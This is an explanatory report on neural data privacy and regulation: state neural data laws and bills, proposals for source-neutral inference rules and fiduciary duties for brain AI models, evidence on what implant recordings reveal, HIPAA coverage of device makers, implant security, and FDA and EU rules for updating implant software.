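Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) counted nine neural data bills in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. One Illinois bill, SB 2994, borrowed much of Montana's wording but would have avoided Montana's problem with genetic data, because it covered any organisation that collects, uses or analyses neurotechnology data. It would have let people sue for at least $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

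By July, five states had neural data laws and a Delaware bill was awaiting signature, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). Vermont was the only new state among the five, and Delaware has since become the sixth. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) reports that Alabama, Louisiana and Oklahoma also passed general privacy laws in the first half of the year, but Pluribus did not count these as neural data laws.

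Vermont enacted two relevant laws. One, the Vermont General Assembly's *No. 101* (2026), which the governor signed on 18 May, recognises six rights, including mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality". According to Cooley, the final version dropped the original bill's definitions of terms such as "brain-computer interface" and its provision allowing people to sue. The law requires the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to propose definitions and recommend further protections by 15 January 2027.

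A general privacy law that the governor signed on 16 June is likely to have more effect. It treats neural data as sensitive, so companies will need consent to process it and must assess the risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

The law covers companies that handle sensitive data from at least 3,000 people in Vermont, or that meet other thresholds based on total customers and data sales. A small BCI company may have only a few patients there. But separate rules on health data apply to businesses of any size, so it would still need consent to sell data it used to identify a patient's medical condition. HIPAA and research exemptions still apply.

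Delaware's governor signed HB 380 on 2 September. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that, under the law, a company may sell sensitive data only if the sale is strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested. The company must also give clear notice, obtain consent and keep a record of it for five years. Consent alone would therefore not allow an implant maker to sell recordings for an unrelated depression product.

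Delaware also treats inferences as sensitive if they are "used to reveal or identify" a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*. A depression score might therefore be protected as health information even if it was inferred from someone's typing.

In September 2025 the Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use neural data and other information that can reveal mental states, and to recommend protections, but it would not itself give patients new rights against a company. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

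### Regulating inferences from any kind of data

A law limited to neural data can fail to cover the same inference when it is drawn from other data. Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score might come from a device that records brain signals, or from the applicant's writing and old posts. The applicant could lose the job either way, but a neural data law might cover only the brain signals.

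Such scores can cause harm even when they are inaccurate. Horiuchi cites research in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated personality traits from Facebook posts. The estimates correlated weakly with people's descriptions of themselves (0.29 on average), but an employer might still rely on them.

Horiuchi's answer is a "source-neutral" rule, which would apply when three conditions hold:

- Technology produces or materially shapes an output such as a score, label or alert, or someone has set up a system to produce one.
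- Someone presents or uses the output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, remembers, intends or decides, or of a similar mental characteristic.
- The output is linked, or could reasonably be linked, to an identifiable person.

Horiuchi wants the law to cover scores even when they are inaccurate, without treating them as facts about someone's mind. The rule would exclude ordinary word prediction, and it would cover a heart-rate reading only if someone used the reading to infer anxiety or another mental state.

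Once the rule applies, six further questions determine how strict the duties are. They ask about consent to automated interventions, secrecy, major decisions, pressure to agree, conditions such as surgery or vulnerability, and serious errors that would be hard to reverse. The duties add up from one tier to the next:

| Level | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | None of the conditions below applies | Explain the inference and its limits; give notice; allow deletion; do not share the data by default |
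| Tier 2 | Invasive recording, close integration with the body, continuous monitoring, a vulnerable user, or disclosure of a core attribute | Test accuracy for the stated use; obtain renewable permission; provide a way to pause |
| Tier 3 | A major decision, such as one about a job or insurance; serious disadvantage for refusing; or a foreseeable serious error that would be hard to reverse | Obtain independent review; test the system in its actual use; let people contest results or suspend the system |
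| Presumptive ban | A significant automated intervention without valid consent; or a secret or coercive inference about a core attribute, for a major decision or manipulation | Stop, unless a narrow legal exception applies |

A "core attribute" is something like mental health, religious or political commitment, or intention. Manipulation here means trying to impair someone's judgment by exploiting a weakness the system has inferred.

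An experimental stimulator that estimated a depressed patient's mood would be in at least Tier 2 because it requires surgery. It would move to Tier 3 if a serious error would be hard to reverse. The presumptive ban would apply if someone operated it without valid consent and it materially changed the patient's treatment. An adaptive stimulator that responds to beta power in Parkinson's disease would probably fall outside the rule, because it tracks a signal linked to movement rather than estimating the patient's mental state.

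One objection is that the law should ban harmful activities, such as manipulation or unfair hiring, without creating a new category of inference. Horiuchi considers this the most serious alternative and accepts that a direct ban should take priority where legislators can define the harm clearly. But some duties are useful before anyone uses a score. For example, a developer should record how it calibrated a system and whether the person cooperated. An employer who received a score from a clinical device could then see that nobody had tested it for hiring.

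The proposal has another weakness that matters especially for implants. The rule does not cover a technology merely because it could infer mental states, so a company might keep years of raw brain recordings outside the rule until it had a decoder worth using on them. A neural data law could protect those recordings from the start, which is an advantage if Colorado's legislators are right that patients cannot foresee what later software will decode.

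Combining the two approaches would make sense for implants. Stored recordings need protection before anyone makes an inference from them, and harmful inferences need regulation even if they come from other data. Horiuchi's tiers would still need testing, since Horiuchi concedes that the thresholds are provisional and that nobody has shown they improve results.

### Duties of loyalty

Consent can also fail when a patient knows which brain signals a company collects but cannot tell how its software interprets or acts on them. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) therefore propose fiduciary duties for AI models that work with brain data. The law requires a fiduciary to act in another person's interests, as a lawyer must for a client.

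They are particularly concerned with brain foundation models, which learn general patterns from large collections of recordings before developers adapt them to specific tasks. One such model, BrainWave, learned from more than 40,000 hours of recordings from electrodes on the scalp and inside the skull. A similar model inside a BCI might interpret a signal and act on it within milliseconds, before the user could notice or object.

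The proposal would impose three duties. Loyalty would require the system to work for the user's benefit, care would require competence and caution, and confidentiality would limit who could learn what the system found. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that privacy laws mostly control who can see data but do much less to prevent subtle influence on the person the data came from.

A duty of loyalty could forbid several things that a consent rule might allow:

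- A BCI company discloses that sponsors can influence its word suggestions, and the user accepts because no other device is available. The system then favours a sponsor's product when the user wants to name a competitor's.
- A company uses brain recordings, with permission, to work out when a patient is most likely to agree to an expensive upgrade.
- A stimulator makes its user feel slightly better after a purchase, as the terms of service disclosed.

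In each case, the company has permission but uses its access to the brain for its own benefit and against the user's interests. Unlike the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, a duty of loyalty would not require proof of significant harm. If legislators extended the duty to everyone who held the data, it could also apply to a language-model supplier the patient had never heard of.

But fiduciary law still leaves some room for consent. A client can often agree to a lawyer's conflict of interest after full disclosure, and companies would try to use the same exception. Legislators would have to make some conflicts impossible to waive, at least where the user depends on the implant to speak or move.

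A company's duties to patients and shareholders may also conflict. In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a similar proposal for online platforms, arguing that directors who owe duties to shareholders could not also put users first. The objection applies to an implant maker that wants to earn money from its data, but it is not decisive, because a statute can require the company to give patients' interests priority. Safety law already limits how the company makes a profit in the same way.

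A duty of loyalty is harder to apply when a patient's wishes conflict with their welfare. For example, a patient with depression might want stronger stimulation because it feels good, while the clinician thinks the stimulation is causing reckless behaviour. A model trained to serve the patient would need some way to choose between the patient's wishes and welfare, which a general duty of loyalty does not provide.

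Bhattacharjee and colleagues want developers to build the duties into the software through training and a "guardian model". They also call for legislation, oversight bodies and changes to how companies are run. The legal measures are essential because an injured patient cannot sue a model. The most practical version of this proposal would place the duties on the company and treat the software design as one way of meeting them.

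Vermont's H.812, the "Duty of Data Loyalty Act", was introduced in January 2026. JD Supra's *U.S. Privacy Laws Legislative Update* describes it as largely based on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, an earlier federal bill. The federal bill's section on loyalty mainly limited how data could be collected and used, so it was much narrower than the duty that Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose.

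### Which proposals bind anyone now

As of early December 2026, only some of the measures that protect neural data or the mind by name are binding:

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment | In force since 2021 | The Chilean state; courts can also apply it in cases against companies |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Adopted in 2025 | Nobody |
| Colorado | In force since 7 August 2024 | Organisations that meet the size or data-sale thresholds |
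| California | In force since 1 January 2025 | For-profit businesses that meet a revenue, size or data-sale threshold |
| Montana | In force since 1 October 2025 | Mainly organisations that handle genetic data; separate limits apply to government |
| Connecticut | In force since 1 July 2026 | Businesses that control sensitive data or meet other thresholds |
| Vermont's list of neurological rights | In force since 18 May 2026 | No business has specific duties under it |
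| Delaware | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Nobody yet |
| Vermont's general privacy law | Starts on 1 January 2028 | Nobody yet |
| MIND Act | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Nobody |
| Source-neutral rule and fiduciary duties for brain models | Academic proposals | Nobody |

Even where a state law applies, patients usually have to rely on public officials to enforce it. Colorado and Connecticut do not let individuals sue under their privacy acts, and California allows such suits only over certain data breaches. A patient who discovered that an implant maker had sold recordings without permission could complain to the state, but might need to sue under a different law to get compensation.

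## What implant recordings reveal and who may use them

Legislators who protected neural data were worried about what software could extract from it. What software can extract depends on where the electrodes are, how detailed the recording is and how much the user has helped to train the decoder.

### Intended speech and movement

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used a speech BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours. His 256 electrodes record from the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. Over nearly two years he produced 1.96 million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job.

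Researchers usually measure accuracy by the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the decoder gets wrong, *D* the number it leaves out, *I* the number it adds, and *N* the number of words in the intended sentence. When the man repeated sentences from a screen, the latest decoder had an error rate of about 0.8% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In everyday conversation, which was harder, he rated 53% of the decoded sentences fully correct and 26% mostly correct, and he corrected another 13% himself.

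These are among the best results reported. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) gives an error rate of 23.8% for a different participant in 2023, with a vocabulary of the same size. A survey, *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), describes a locked-in participant on a ventilator who had long been unable to speak. The error rate for this participant was 22% with a vocabulary of only 50 words, and 48% at best with an unrestricted vocabulary. Some of the people who most need a speech BCI may therefore benefit much less from it.

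The man in Card and colleagues' study had to do a great deal to train the decoder, which learned from sentences he had read from a screen or confirmed as correct in conversation. After months of this, he needed at most 20 practice sentences at the start of a day.

Decoders can also detect intended movement. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a man with a spinal cord injury who typed by attempting to move his paralysed fingers. The decoder distinguished 30 finger movements. His speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110 while accuracy stayed the same, which suggests he was learning a skill.

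Electrodes can also reveal more than they were meant to record. In Card and colleagues' study, the electrodes in the man's speech area picked up imagined hand movements well enough for him to control a cursor for about two hours a day.

### Inner speech

Many people talk silently to themselves while they think or read. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied this inner speech in four people with paralysis. Three of them imagined saying sentences from a screen while a decoder produced text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the error rates ranged from 26% to 54%. The decoder was trained on up to an hour of imagined sentences, plus earlier recordings of attempted speech.

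The researchers then looked for inner speech they had not asked for. One woman memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick to match. The researchers could detect the directions in her recordings, apparently because she was repeating them to herself. They could no longer detect the directions when the task used a single arrow, or a drawing of lines that she had less reason to put into words. The effect was weaker in a second participant.

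In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. But the decoder was limited to number words. When it could use a full vocabulary, it produced an average of just 0.45 numbers per trial for one participant and 2.0 for the other.

When participants thought about prompts such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought and had no reliable way to check whether the occasional plausible phrase matched what the participant had been thinking.

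All of these people cooperated and none tried to hide a thought, so the experiments measured accidental leakage, not extraction against someone's will. A person who resisted could refuse to produce the sentences needed to train a decoder, and Khajehnejad and colleagues report that decoders trained on one person often work poorly on another. Someone who already relies on a speech BCI has less protection, because their training data and decoder already exist. Kunz and colleagues found that even a decoder trained only on attempted speech could pick up some inner speech.

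They tested two safeguards:

- **Training the decoder to ignore inner speech.** The researchers labelled imagined sentences as silence. This works partly because attempted speech carries a separate signal of the intention to move. On stored recordings, the decoder still handled attempted speech well and produced very little during inner speech, but the researchers have not tested it in live use.
- **A mental password.** A BCI that decodes inner speech stays locked until the user thinks of a keyword. In live tests with one woman, the system was right about whether she had used the keyword 98.75% of the time.

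Both safeguards limit what the decoder produces, but the implant still records the signal. Anyone with the raw recording could run a different decoder on it.

The risk of surveillance also depends on where the electrodes are. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (Sankaran and Chiong, 2026) argues that signals in the speech motor cortex usually accompany a deliberate attempt to speak. Signals that represent meaning are also active when someone watches a film or thinks privately, so decoding them carries a greater risk. But some people have damage to the motor cortex and may need a decoder that works from meaning. Sankaran and Chiong therefore oppose banning such decoders and want researchers to test whether each decoder responds only when the user means to communicate.

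That test would help judge a particular device, but not what others later do with the method. A reply to their article, *Promises but Also Perils*, points out that a technique developed to restore speech may spread to other uses, whatever its inventors intended.

### Mood and symptoms

Recording a symptom needs less help from the patient, because the implant can do it while the patient rests. *Pallidal alpha activity is an electrophysiological biomarker of symptom severity* (Vissani, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 people with DBS for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). At the first recording session, people with worse symptoms tended to have stronger activity between 7 and 14 hertz. The correlation was 0.70, so the signal accounted for about half of the variation in severity (0.70² = 0.49).

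The signal was much worse at tracking one person over time. Changes in the signal had a correlation of only 0.34 with changes in symptoms, which accounts for about 12% of the variation, so it would be a poor way to tell whether a particular patient was having a bad week.

Researchers have found similar signals in people with depression. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, Valerie Voon's team recorded from 26 patients before long-term stimulation began and found that slow activity in two brain regions predicted how well they would be 3, 6 and 12 months later. The activity in one region also tracked passing anxiety. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* reports that the signals predicted changes in depression and anxiety but not in anhedonia, the loss of pleasure.

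None of these signals reveals what a patient is anxious or obsessive about. An insurer who knows that someone has an implant for severe OCD already knows a good deal about that person, and might learn little more from the recording. A prediction of who will benefit from treatment is more worrying, because an insurer could use it to refuse to pay.

### From the implant to the hospital record

Return to the epilepsy stimulator that sends recordings to its maker's cloud, and suppose that they pass through a phone app first and that a neurologist copies a summary into the hospital record. Different rules apply along the way:

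| Place | HIPAA | Other US law | GDPR, if the patient is in the EU | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | Does not regulate the patient's own device | FDA rules on safety and security | Applies to a company or hospital that decides what to record and why | The patient may not know what the implant stores |
| Phone | Covers the app's provider only if HIPAA already binds that provider | Consumer protection and state privacy law | Applies to the app's provider, but not to the patient's private use | Other apps may receive the patient's data |
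| Company cloud | Depends on the company's role | Consumer protection and state privacy law, with exemptions | Applies | The company may hold a copy that HIPAA does not cover |
| Hospital record | Applies to almost every hospital | State medical privacy law | Applies | The record may omit the raw recording |

If the implant is part of a trial, the protocol and consent form also govern the recording at every step.

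The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal consumer law, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could act against a company that promised not to share recordings and then sold them. It would have a harder case against a company that disclosed the sale in its terms.

How the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies depends less on what kind of organisation holds the data. Recordings of an identifiable patient's symptoms are health data, which a company can use only on specific grounds such as explicit consent, medical care or scientific research. The company must normally use them only for the purpose it collected them for, but the GDPR treats later scientific research as compatible with that purpose if there are suitable safeguards.

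The GDPR does not cover anonymous data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. A software firm that received coded brain recordings might therefore not have some of the duties that the implant maker still has.

### Whether HIPAA covers device makers

People often say that device makers fall outside HIPAA. Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy, says that the law does not apply to them directly "in most cases". Saver and Saver argue more cautiously that HIPAA may not protect implant data that a manufacturer collects for its own use.

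The regulation has no exemption for device makers. Its text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, and health care providers who send health information electronically in connection with certain transactions, such as insurance claims. It also covers "business associates", which handle patient information on behalf of one of these organisations. What matters is therefore what the company does:

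- **It sells the implant to a hospital and has no further role.** HIPAA does not cover it. OCR (2019), the federal office that enforces HIPAA, confirms that a sale alone does not make a company a business associate.
- **It helps a doctor adjust the implant for a particular patient.** This is health care, according to HHS's *When may a covered health care provider disclose protected health information*. The company is then a health care provider, but HIPAA binds it only if it also carries out one of the listed electronic transactions.
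- **It stores or analyses recordings for the hospital.** It may then be a business associate, as OFW Law's *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance on Dissemination of Patient-Specific Data* explains.

HIPAA can apply to medical device companies. Makers of brain implants are more likely than many of these companies to fall under it, because their staff often help program the implants and their servers may store recordings for clinicians.

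But the second case leaves a large gap in HIPAA's protection. A hospital can send a patient's recording to the company for treatment without the patient's written authorisation or a business associate contract, and it does not have to limit the data to the minimum necessary. If the company neither bills insurers electronically nor carries out another transaction listed under HIPAA, the law does not protect its copy. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that some hospitals insist on a contract anyway.

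A hospital can also send data to a manufacturer for work on a device's "quality, safety, or effectiveness". HHS advice from 2004 gives reporting injuries and tracking products as examples. A company might argue that training a better decoder also improves effectiveness, but the advice does not address this.

### Consent and model training

Different rules apply in a clinical trial. According to HHS, a hospital doesn't need a business associate contract to share patient information with a researcher. It generally does need the patient's authorisation, unless an exception applies, such as a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. Once the hospital has shared the information, HIPAA may not cover the researcher's copy.

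State privacy laws seldom fill this gap, because most of them exempt research data. Kristen Mathews, a privacy lawyer at Cooley, told the news site The Record that US trial rules leave most details about data rights to the consent form. No uniform standard covers what the form should say about those rights, but federal rules do require it to describe how far the researchers will keep records confidential. For federally funded research, the form must also say whether they might remove identifying details and use the data in other studies without asking participants again.

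Participants can learn very little from company websites about how their recordings may be used. Synchron's *Privacy Policy* does not apply to the company's clinical trials and refers readers to the protocol and consent form. Paradromics says it treats neural signals as "sensitive personal information", but it also refers participants to separate consent documents for the details.

In Card and colleagues' study, the researchers saved data from every session and used them to train later decoders, unless the man with the implant had switched on a "privacy mode". The data even included his conversations at home with family and friends. This arrangement seems reasonable, since he benefited directly from a better decoder and could stop the recording at any time. Privacy mode also let him decide about each conversation, which he could not have done on a consent form before surgery.

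A company that used the same recordings to train a product for other people would need a stronger justification. The patient might get no benefit, and deleting a recording later would not remove what a model had already learned from it. Consent forms should ask about the two uses separately and explain that withdrawing consent may not undo training.

Sharing research data creates a similar problem. Kunz and colleagues put the neural data from their inner speech study in a public archive, which lets other researchers check the results but also lets anyone try a better decoder on the data in ten years. Removing names may not be enough to keep participants anonymous. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which newer machine-learning methods identified people from supposedly anonymous chest X-rays and heart recordings.

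### Security

Consent does not protect recordings from theft. Bagley and colleagues find possible weaknesses in the supply chain, the implant's electronics and built-in software, its wireless link, the phone or computer, the cloud and the machine-learning models. An attacker might use these weaknesses to steal recordings or interfere with the implant.

Researchers have attacked real implant products in the laboratory. In 2018 a team at KU Leuven in Belgium reported that a widely used neurostimulator and the external device that programs it exchanged messages without encrypting them or checking who sent them. There appears to be no confirmed case of a malicious attack on a brain implant in a patient. This is reassuring about physical harm but less so about privacy, because a patient would not feel someone copying recordings from a server.

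Stolen recordings may also become more useful over time. A thief could keep encrypted data until someone could break the encryption, or keep readable data until decoders improved. Bagley and colleagues cite a study in which researchers identified more than fifty kinds of mental process from brain scans that others had archived for unrelated purposes. They advise companies to consider, when deciding how long to keep recordings, what software might extract from them by the end of that period. This is also good advice for data that a company holds lawfully.

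Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers to deal with cybersecurity when they apply to sell a device that contains software and can connect to the internet. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, they must:

- submit a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale;
- have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure;
- provide updates and patches;
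- list the device's software components, including open-source ones.

The FDA updated its guidance on these submissions in February 2026. Section 524B does not apply to an application to begin a trial, so it does not yet cover Neuralink's or Paradromics' BCIs. The FDA can still consider security when it weighs a trial's risks. If HIPAA covers the company, the law's security rule also requires the company to safeguard electronic patient information.

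### Whether neural data are special

Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, distinguishes two privacy risks that people often confuse. One is that someone decodes what a person is thinking, feeling or intending at that moment. The other is that someone uses brain data to infer a trait or a risk, such as a tendency to depression, without decoding any thought.

There is good evidence that recordings from the speech cortex can reveal a sentence that someone was trying to say, which no heart monitor or blood test can do. Unintended decoding of inner speech has been limited so far, but it is enough to justify strict control of these recordings and the decoders trained on them.

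Even so, the text a speech BCI produces may reveal more than the neural recording. The man in Card and colleagues' study generated almost two million words, including private conversations, which anyone with access could read without a decoder. A law that protected only his brain signals would not cover the transcript, which is the easiest part to misuse.

The case is weaker for inferences about traits and symptoms. The OCD and depression signals are sensitive, but so are many other medical measurements. Ienca compares the risk of discrimination with that from genetic or behavioural data, but thinks brain data make it worse because they are unusually rich, cover long periods and do not depend on the person's choice. For example, a speech BCI's recordings might also reveal cognitive decline or a response to medication. This is plausible, but the results so far come from small groups of patients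 whose doctors already knew their diagnoses.

The evidence therefore does not support treating all nervous system recordings alike. A stimulator's ten-minute averages of beta power reveal far less than raw signals from 256 electrodes in the speech cortex. Stricter rules make most sense where a recording is detailed, comes from an area involved in language, or is stored with a decoder trained on the same person. Ienca would require consent for a specific purpose before anyone decoded a mental state. For other inferences, he would require independent oversight and limits on the purposes allowed.

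By deleting raw recordings after training a decoder, a company could remove much of the risk that future software poses, but it might then lack the data to train a better decoder.

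## How approval deals with software that changes after implantation

Training a better decoder means changing the software in an implant that a regulator may already have approved on evidence from an earlier version.

### Why the software has to change

Decoders become less accurate as brain signals drift from the patterns the decoders learned. Lampert and colleagues list scarring around the electrodes among the causes. Suppose a decoder counts the voltage spikes that cross a fixed threshold and treats a high count as a strong attempt to move. If scarring makes the spikes smaller, fewer cross the threshold, and the decoder treats the same attempt as weak.

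Retraining does not always solve this, because the user and the decoder adapt to each other, as Khajehnejad and colleagues describe. A retrained decoder may fit last month's signals better but confuse a user who has learned to work with the old one.

Stimulators have a milder version of the problem. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, beta power is generally stable for months or years once the brain has recovered from surgery, but it varies within and between days and shifts with medication, so clinicians need to review the thresholds periodically. Parkinson's News Today's *Adaptive DBS consistently eased Parkinson’s symptoms in man, 61* describes a patient whose settings stayed appropriate for long periods without any change to the algorithm.

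Better electrodes might slow the drift. In October, Paradromics (2026) announced more than four years of stable recording and decoding in two sheep. This is a company's result from only two animals. Steadier electrodes also would not stop a disease from progressing or a doctor from changing a drug dose.

Some researchers want the implant to do more of the adjusting itself. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson’s disease* describes a learned model that predicts how beta power will change over months, as a step towards a stimulator that tunes itself. The study had only four patients.

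### Four kinds of change

Whether a change needs a new review depends mainly on who makes it and whether the regulator has already assessed how they make it.

| Change | Example | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprogramming by a clinician | A neurologist moves a threshold on the tablet | No new review if the setting is within the approved range | No new review if the setting is within the approved range |
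| Automatic adjustment within set limits | A stimulator raises its current when beta power rises | The FDA reviews the rule and its limits before sale, not each adjustment | The notified body reviews the rule and its limits before sale, not each adjustment |
| Periodic recalibration | A BCI user reads practice sentences and the software refits the decoder | Probably no new review if the approved device includes the procedure; otherwise a new application or an approved change control plan | Probably no new review if the notified body has assessed the procedure; otherwise its approval |
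| New model from the manufacturer | A company replaces the symptom detector in every implant | A new application if the change affects safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it | Notified body approval if the change could affect safety or performance |

A company with premarket approval (PMA) applies to the FDA for a supplement when it makes a change that affects the device's safety or effectiveness. It can put other changes in its periodic reports to the agency.

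Recalibration is the hardest of these changes to classify. A company could argue that refitting a decoder to its user is part of how the approved device works, like an audiologist adjusting a hearing aid. But refitting changes the model's parameters, and the FDA's guidance on planned changes covers AI models that update automatically or differently for each patient. No long-term BCI has FDA approval yet, so the agency has not had to decide the question for a marketed device.

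The EU's AI Act will add another test once its high-risk duties apply to implants. A "substantial modification" will require a new conformity assessment, unless the manufacturer defined the change in advance and the first assessment covered it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this advance definition must be. Device law has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification", so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update by two different tests.

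### ADAPT-PD and automatic adjustment

The best evidence on automatic adjustment within set limits comes from ADAPT-PD, the main trial of adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports its results. The trial enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe between December 2020 and July 2022. Their average age was 62, and all were stable on continuous stimulation and medication.

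Clinicians first set up the single-threshold and dual-threshold modes for each participant. People who tolerated both spent 30 days in each, in random order and without knowing which was on. People who tolerated only one mode tried just that one. Medication stayed the same throughout these assessments. Participants could then keep their chosen mode for another ten months.

The researchers evaluated 40 people in dual-threshold mode and 35 in single-threshold mode. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that 30 took part in the crossover, which implies that about 45 of the original 68 tried at least one mode for the full period. The results therefore describe people for whom clinicians had found workable settings.

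The main measure was how many hours a day participants recorded good movement without troublesome dyskinesia. A participant met the goal if adaptive stimulation reduced those hours by less than two compared with continuous stimulation, and success required at least half of participants to meet it. The goal was met by 91% of participants in the dual-threshold mode and 79% in the single-threshold mode.

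This was a lenient standard, since someone who lost an hour and a half of good movement every day would have counted as a success. The original limit was one standard deviation, and the researchers added the two-hour limit after the fact.

The average gain of about 1.4 hours is more encouraging, but participants knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, which may have affected their diary entries. Koeglsperger and colleagues add that the gain is close to the smallest that patients would find meaningful. They think careful reprogramming of continuous stimulation often achieves about as much.

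All but one of the side effects from stimulation resolved while clinicians set up and adjusted the system, and no serious device-related events occurred during long-term follow-up. Of the 45 people who entered the long-term phase, 44 stayed on adaptive stimulation. About two-thirds reported that their symptoms fluctuated less, though quality-of-life scores did not change.

However, 45 people are too few to rule out an uncommon harm. If no event occurs among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 45 people that is nearly 7%.

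The ADAPT-PD trial supports letting a fixed rule adjust the current within limits a clinician has chosen, at least in selected patients. Most of the problems arose during set-up, which suggests that choosing the limits needs more care than supervising each adjustment. The trial did not test a controller that learns or software updates sent to existing users.

### The FDA's change control plan

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a change control plan together with a device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Companies can depart from the guidance, but they must follow a plan once the agency has approved it.

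In the 2024 text, the FDA asks for three documents:

- a description of each change, including whether it will happen automatically, how often, and whether every patient will get the same version;
- a protocol for making, testing and releasing the changes;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

In the protocol, the company must explain where its new data will come from, which parts of the model it will retrain, and what score the new version has to reach. It should keep the test data separate from the training data and generally collect the two sets at different sites. If the software controls hardware, as in a stimulator, the company should also test the effect on the hardware.

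The FDA also wants the company to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. Suppose a detector starts by catching 90% of symptoms, and each update may be up to two percentage points worse than the version before. After five updates it could be catching only 80%, even though every update had passed the comparison with the previous version.

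If a new version fails a test, the company must record the failure and not release that change, unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan. For versions that pass, the protocol should explain how the company will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the results. The FDA suggests that the company consider whether it could restore the old version if something goes wrong.

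The agency will consider plans for software that updates itself, but it regards these plans as more complex and suggests firm limits on what the software can change. It also encourages makers of implants and other high-risk devices to discuss a plan with reviewers early.

A plan cannot change what the device is for, and the FDA expects it to contain only a limited number of specific changes. Several of the agency's hypothetical examples show where the boundary lies:

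- A hospital monitor detects when a patient becomes unstable. After retraining, it can also predict instability before it happens. The company needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan had no tests for predictions.
- Software recommends ventilator settings. The company retrains it as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard. It needs a new application even though the plan included the retraining.
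- An app analyses skin lesions for doctors. The company wants to offer it directly to patients, which creates risks that the plan did not consider.

If a manufacturer breaks its plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company sells an adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease that can vary its current between 2.0 and 3.5 milliamps. A learned detector estimates from brain signals whether the patient's movements have become too slow, and if so, the stimulator raises the current. The company now wants to send every patient an update that raises the maximum current to 4.0 milliamps and includes a detector retrained on recordings from more people.

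The new ceiling is only 14% higher, but the energy that the implant delivers rises with the square of the current:

energy per second = *I*² × *R* × pulse width × frequency

Here *I* is the current and *R* is the electrical resistance of the tissue and electrodes. If everything else stays the same, the maximum energy rises by about 31%, because (4.0 / 3.5)² ≈ 1.31. The battery would drain faster at the maximum current. The current would also spread further through the brain, which could cause slurred speech or involuntary movement in some patients.

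The detector needs a different kind of test. Suppose the company's plan requires the detector to catch at least 88% of slow periods and to raise false alarms in no more than 5% of normal ones. The retrained version catches 93%, which is better than before, but raises false alarms in 7%. The company cannot release it under the plan, even if its engineers think the improvement is worth the extra false alarms.

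The two changes also affect each other. With the old software, a false alarm could push the current no higher than 3.5 milliamps, but with the update it could reach 4.0. A company that tested the new detector only with the old ceiling, and the new ceiling only with the old detector, would miss this, so it needs to test the two changes together.

Whether the company must apply to the FDA before releasing the update depends on its plan:

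| What the approved plan covers | Retrained detector | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no plan | PMA supplement | PMA supplement |
| Retraining only | No supplement if it passes every test | PMA supplement |
| Both changes | No supplement if it passes every test | No supplement if it passes every test, including with the new detector |

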